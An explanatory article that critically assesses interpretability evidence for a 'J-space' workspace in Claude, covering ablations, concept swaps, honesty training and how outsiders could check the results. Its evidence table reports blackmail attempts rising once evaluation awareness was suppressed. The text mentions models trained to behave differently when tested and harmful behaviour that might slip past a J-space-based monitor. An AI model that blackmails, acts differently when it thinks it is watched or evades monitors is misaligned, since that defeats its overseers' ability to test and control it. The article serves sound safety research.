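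The last row is harder to interpret. In that test, the J-space still represents the original concept while the remainder represents the new one. Gurnee and colleagues conclude that the remainder works through the J-space, but the model may give the original answer because the J-space has a stronger influence, even if the remainder also affects the output by a separate route.

### Where the J-space isn't needed

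Some of the best evidence for the claim comes from tasks on which swaps had no effect. Claude read passages in Spanish, and the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French" in its internal states. Claude then said the language was French and, when asked for a famous author in that language, named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But when it continued the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The word "Spanish" was equally readable from its internal states in every task, so a probe would not have shown which tasks depended on it. The experiment used only eight passages.

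The team also removed the ten most active J-lens directions at each token, with random directions as a control. The strongest version of the J-lens ablation reduced accuracy on two-step questions almost to zero but barely changed results on multiple-choice tests and sentiment judgements. The ablation is therefore specific, but not to reasoning alone, because it also seriously impaired translation and performance on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge.

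Anthropic describes this less carefully in its public summary, stating that the J-space isn't involved in recalling simple facts and that without it Claude "lost its higher-order cognitive functions". The TriviaQA result seems to conflict with the first claim, unless those questions are not simple. The second claim is overstated because the effect depended on the strength of the ablation, and ablation affected performance on school maths problems much less when Claude could write out its reasoning.

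Support for the claim that many processes can use the same J-space content also varies by subject. The researchers swapped one country, month, animal or number for another and asked about its properties, such as a country's capital or language. The model's top answer was the one that fit the swapped-in item in 76 of 192 trials. Swaps succeeded in 42 of 48 trials for countries and none of 48 for numbers. Excluding countries, the success rate was 34 of 144, or 24 per cent. Doubling the strength of the swap raised the number of successes from 76 to 101. Claude may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or the J-lens may have the wrong directions for them, and the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

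### A prediction about training

If Claude reasons with representations of things it might say, training it to say something in one situation should affect how it reasons in others. Gurnee and colleagues tested this prediction by interrupting Haiku 4.5 during tasks, asking it to reflect, and training it only on reflections about ethical principles. They then measured its honesty without interrupting it, on a scale from 0 (best) to 1 (worst).

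| Test | Model | Normal score | Score with ethics-related directions ablated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admitting a fabricated result | Original | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| | Trained | 0.07 | 0.22 |
| Disclosing a hidden instruction to deceive | Original | 0.38 | 0.48 |
| | Trained | 0.05 | 0.23 |

Ablation might make any model less honest, so the original model is a useful control. On the first test, ablation didn't make the original model less honest, and the gap between the two models shrank from 0.18 to 0.03. This strongly suggests that the improvement depended on the directions the researchers removed. On the second test, the original model also got worse, and the gap shrank only from 0.33 to 0.25, so about three quarters of the improvement remained. The researchers chose the directions separately for each test, picking from those that became more active on that test's prompts after training, so new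 prompts would provide a fairer check.

The researchers don't claim that all of Claude's reasoning passes through the J-space. The basic J-lens has directions only for single tokens, so it can find "black" but not "blackmail". It shows which concepts are present but not how they relate, and the researchers can't interpret some of its readings. They also warn that a well-practised harmful behaviour might bypass the J-space, so a monitor that relies on it could miss that behaviour.

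### The three claims under the common tests

The column on evaluation awareness covers the ablation by Gurnee and colleagues, which has the most precise counts. A blank means the paper's main text reports no such test, though an appendix might.

| Test | Evaluation awareness | Concept injection | J-space |
|---|---|---|---|
| Necessity | Mentions of a test fell from 71% to 3%; blackmail attempts rose from 0 to 13 in 180 runs | | Accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero |
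| Sufficiency | | Correct detection and naming in about 20% of trials | Swapping only the J-space part gave the predicted answer in 61% of trials |
| Specificity | | No extra "yes" answers to unrelated questions | Fluent text and multiple-choice answers mostly survived |
| Null baseline | | 0 of 100 without injection; 9 of 100 with random vectors | 28% when swapping the part outside the J-space |
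| Naturalness of the intervention | | | |
| Independent replication | | Detection replicated in open models, but they often named the wrong concept | A small example on an open model |

The sufficiency scores come from inserting or swapping a state while the rest of the model runs normally, so none of them shows whether the state would be enough with everything else ablated, which is what Barez and colleagues' formula measures.

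The claim about the J-space has the most complete evidence, but it is also the broadest. The table supports saying that J-space directions affect two-step answers much more than they affect fluent text. It gives much less support for calling them a global workspace, which depends on how closely their functions match the theory. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that Claude lacks several features of the brain's supposed workspace, such as loops that feed information back within a single step.

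A missing score doesn't always count against a claim. Concept injection has no necessity score because there is no natural "injected thought" to remove, but Mechanistic Validity's tiers would still keep it at the lowest level. In a related experiment on Sonnet 4.5, Gurnee and colleagues disabled the 1 per cent of attention heads that best pass J-space content between tokens. The rate at which the model reported injected concepts fell from 0.54 to 0.09. Disabling the same number of randomly chosen heads didn't lower it. This supports the claim that the reports depend on the J-space heads, but not the claim that the model uses them to report its ordinary states.

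The blank row on naturalness is more worrying. Neither of the two papers behind the table, by Lindsey and by Gurnee and colleagues, reports in its main text how far the altered activations lie from natural ones, or a test that keeps later layers within their normal ranges. The J-space swaps produce sensible, predicted answers, but that doesn't show the altered activations are natural, because Liu and Chen's planted pathways produced such answers too.

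### What can outsiders check?

Outsiders without the weights can still test Claude's ordinary behaviour. For example, they can run the published prompts on a model that is still available and see whether it falsely reports injected thoughts. They can also check the arithmetic and compare a company's summary with its paper, as in the TriviaQA case. But they can't confirm that removing a particular direction from Sonnet 4.5 produced 13 blackmail attempts, or add the missing control.

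Gurnee and colleagues have released code for the J-lens and the raw prompts from their main experiments, and an interactive version runs on open models. Hugging Face's *J-Space* works through a small example on one such model. Replications like this can show that the method works outside Anthropic and that the phenomenon isn't unique to Claude, but they can't verify the figures for Claude. If an open model failed to show the effect, Anthropic could reasonably reply that models differ, as Lindsey found even among versions of Claude.

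Another advantage of open models is that researchers can train them to have a known mechanism. Hua and his colleagues have trained models to act differently in evaluations. Because the researchers know that recognising a test affects such a model's behaviour, they can check whether suppressing that recognition makes the model act as it does when it doesn't recognise a test. An intervention that fails there would be hard to trust in Claude. Success would be weaker evidence, because a trained habit may be easier to find than one that emerged by itself.

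Anthropic also asked outside experts to comment on the J-space study and published their responses in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Two of them, the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache, had several exchanges with Lindsey before publication. They write in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026) that the report changed partly in response to their queries. This shows that outsiders can influence which tests a company runs, but it isn't replication, because Anthropic still ran the experiments.

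A company could make this check stronger without releasing its weights. Outside researchers could specify the prompts, controls and predicted results in advance, and the company could run the experiment and publish every output. For evaluation awareness, they might ask for the same ablation with the same number of unrelated directions, on scenarios that Anthropic's researchers hadn't used. The company would no longer be the only one choosing the tests, though readers would still have to trust that it ran the code as agreed.
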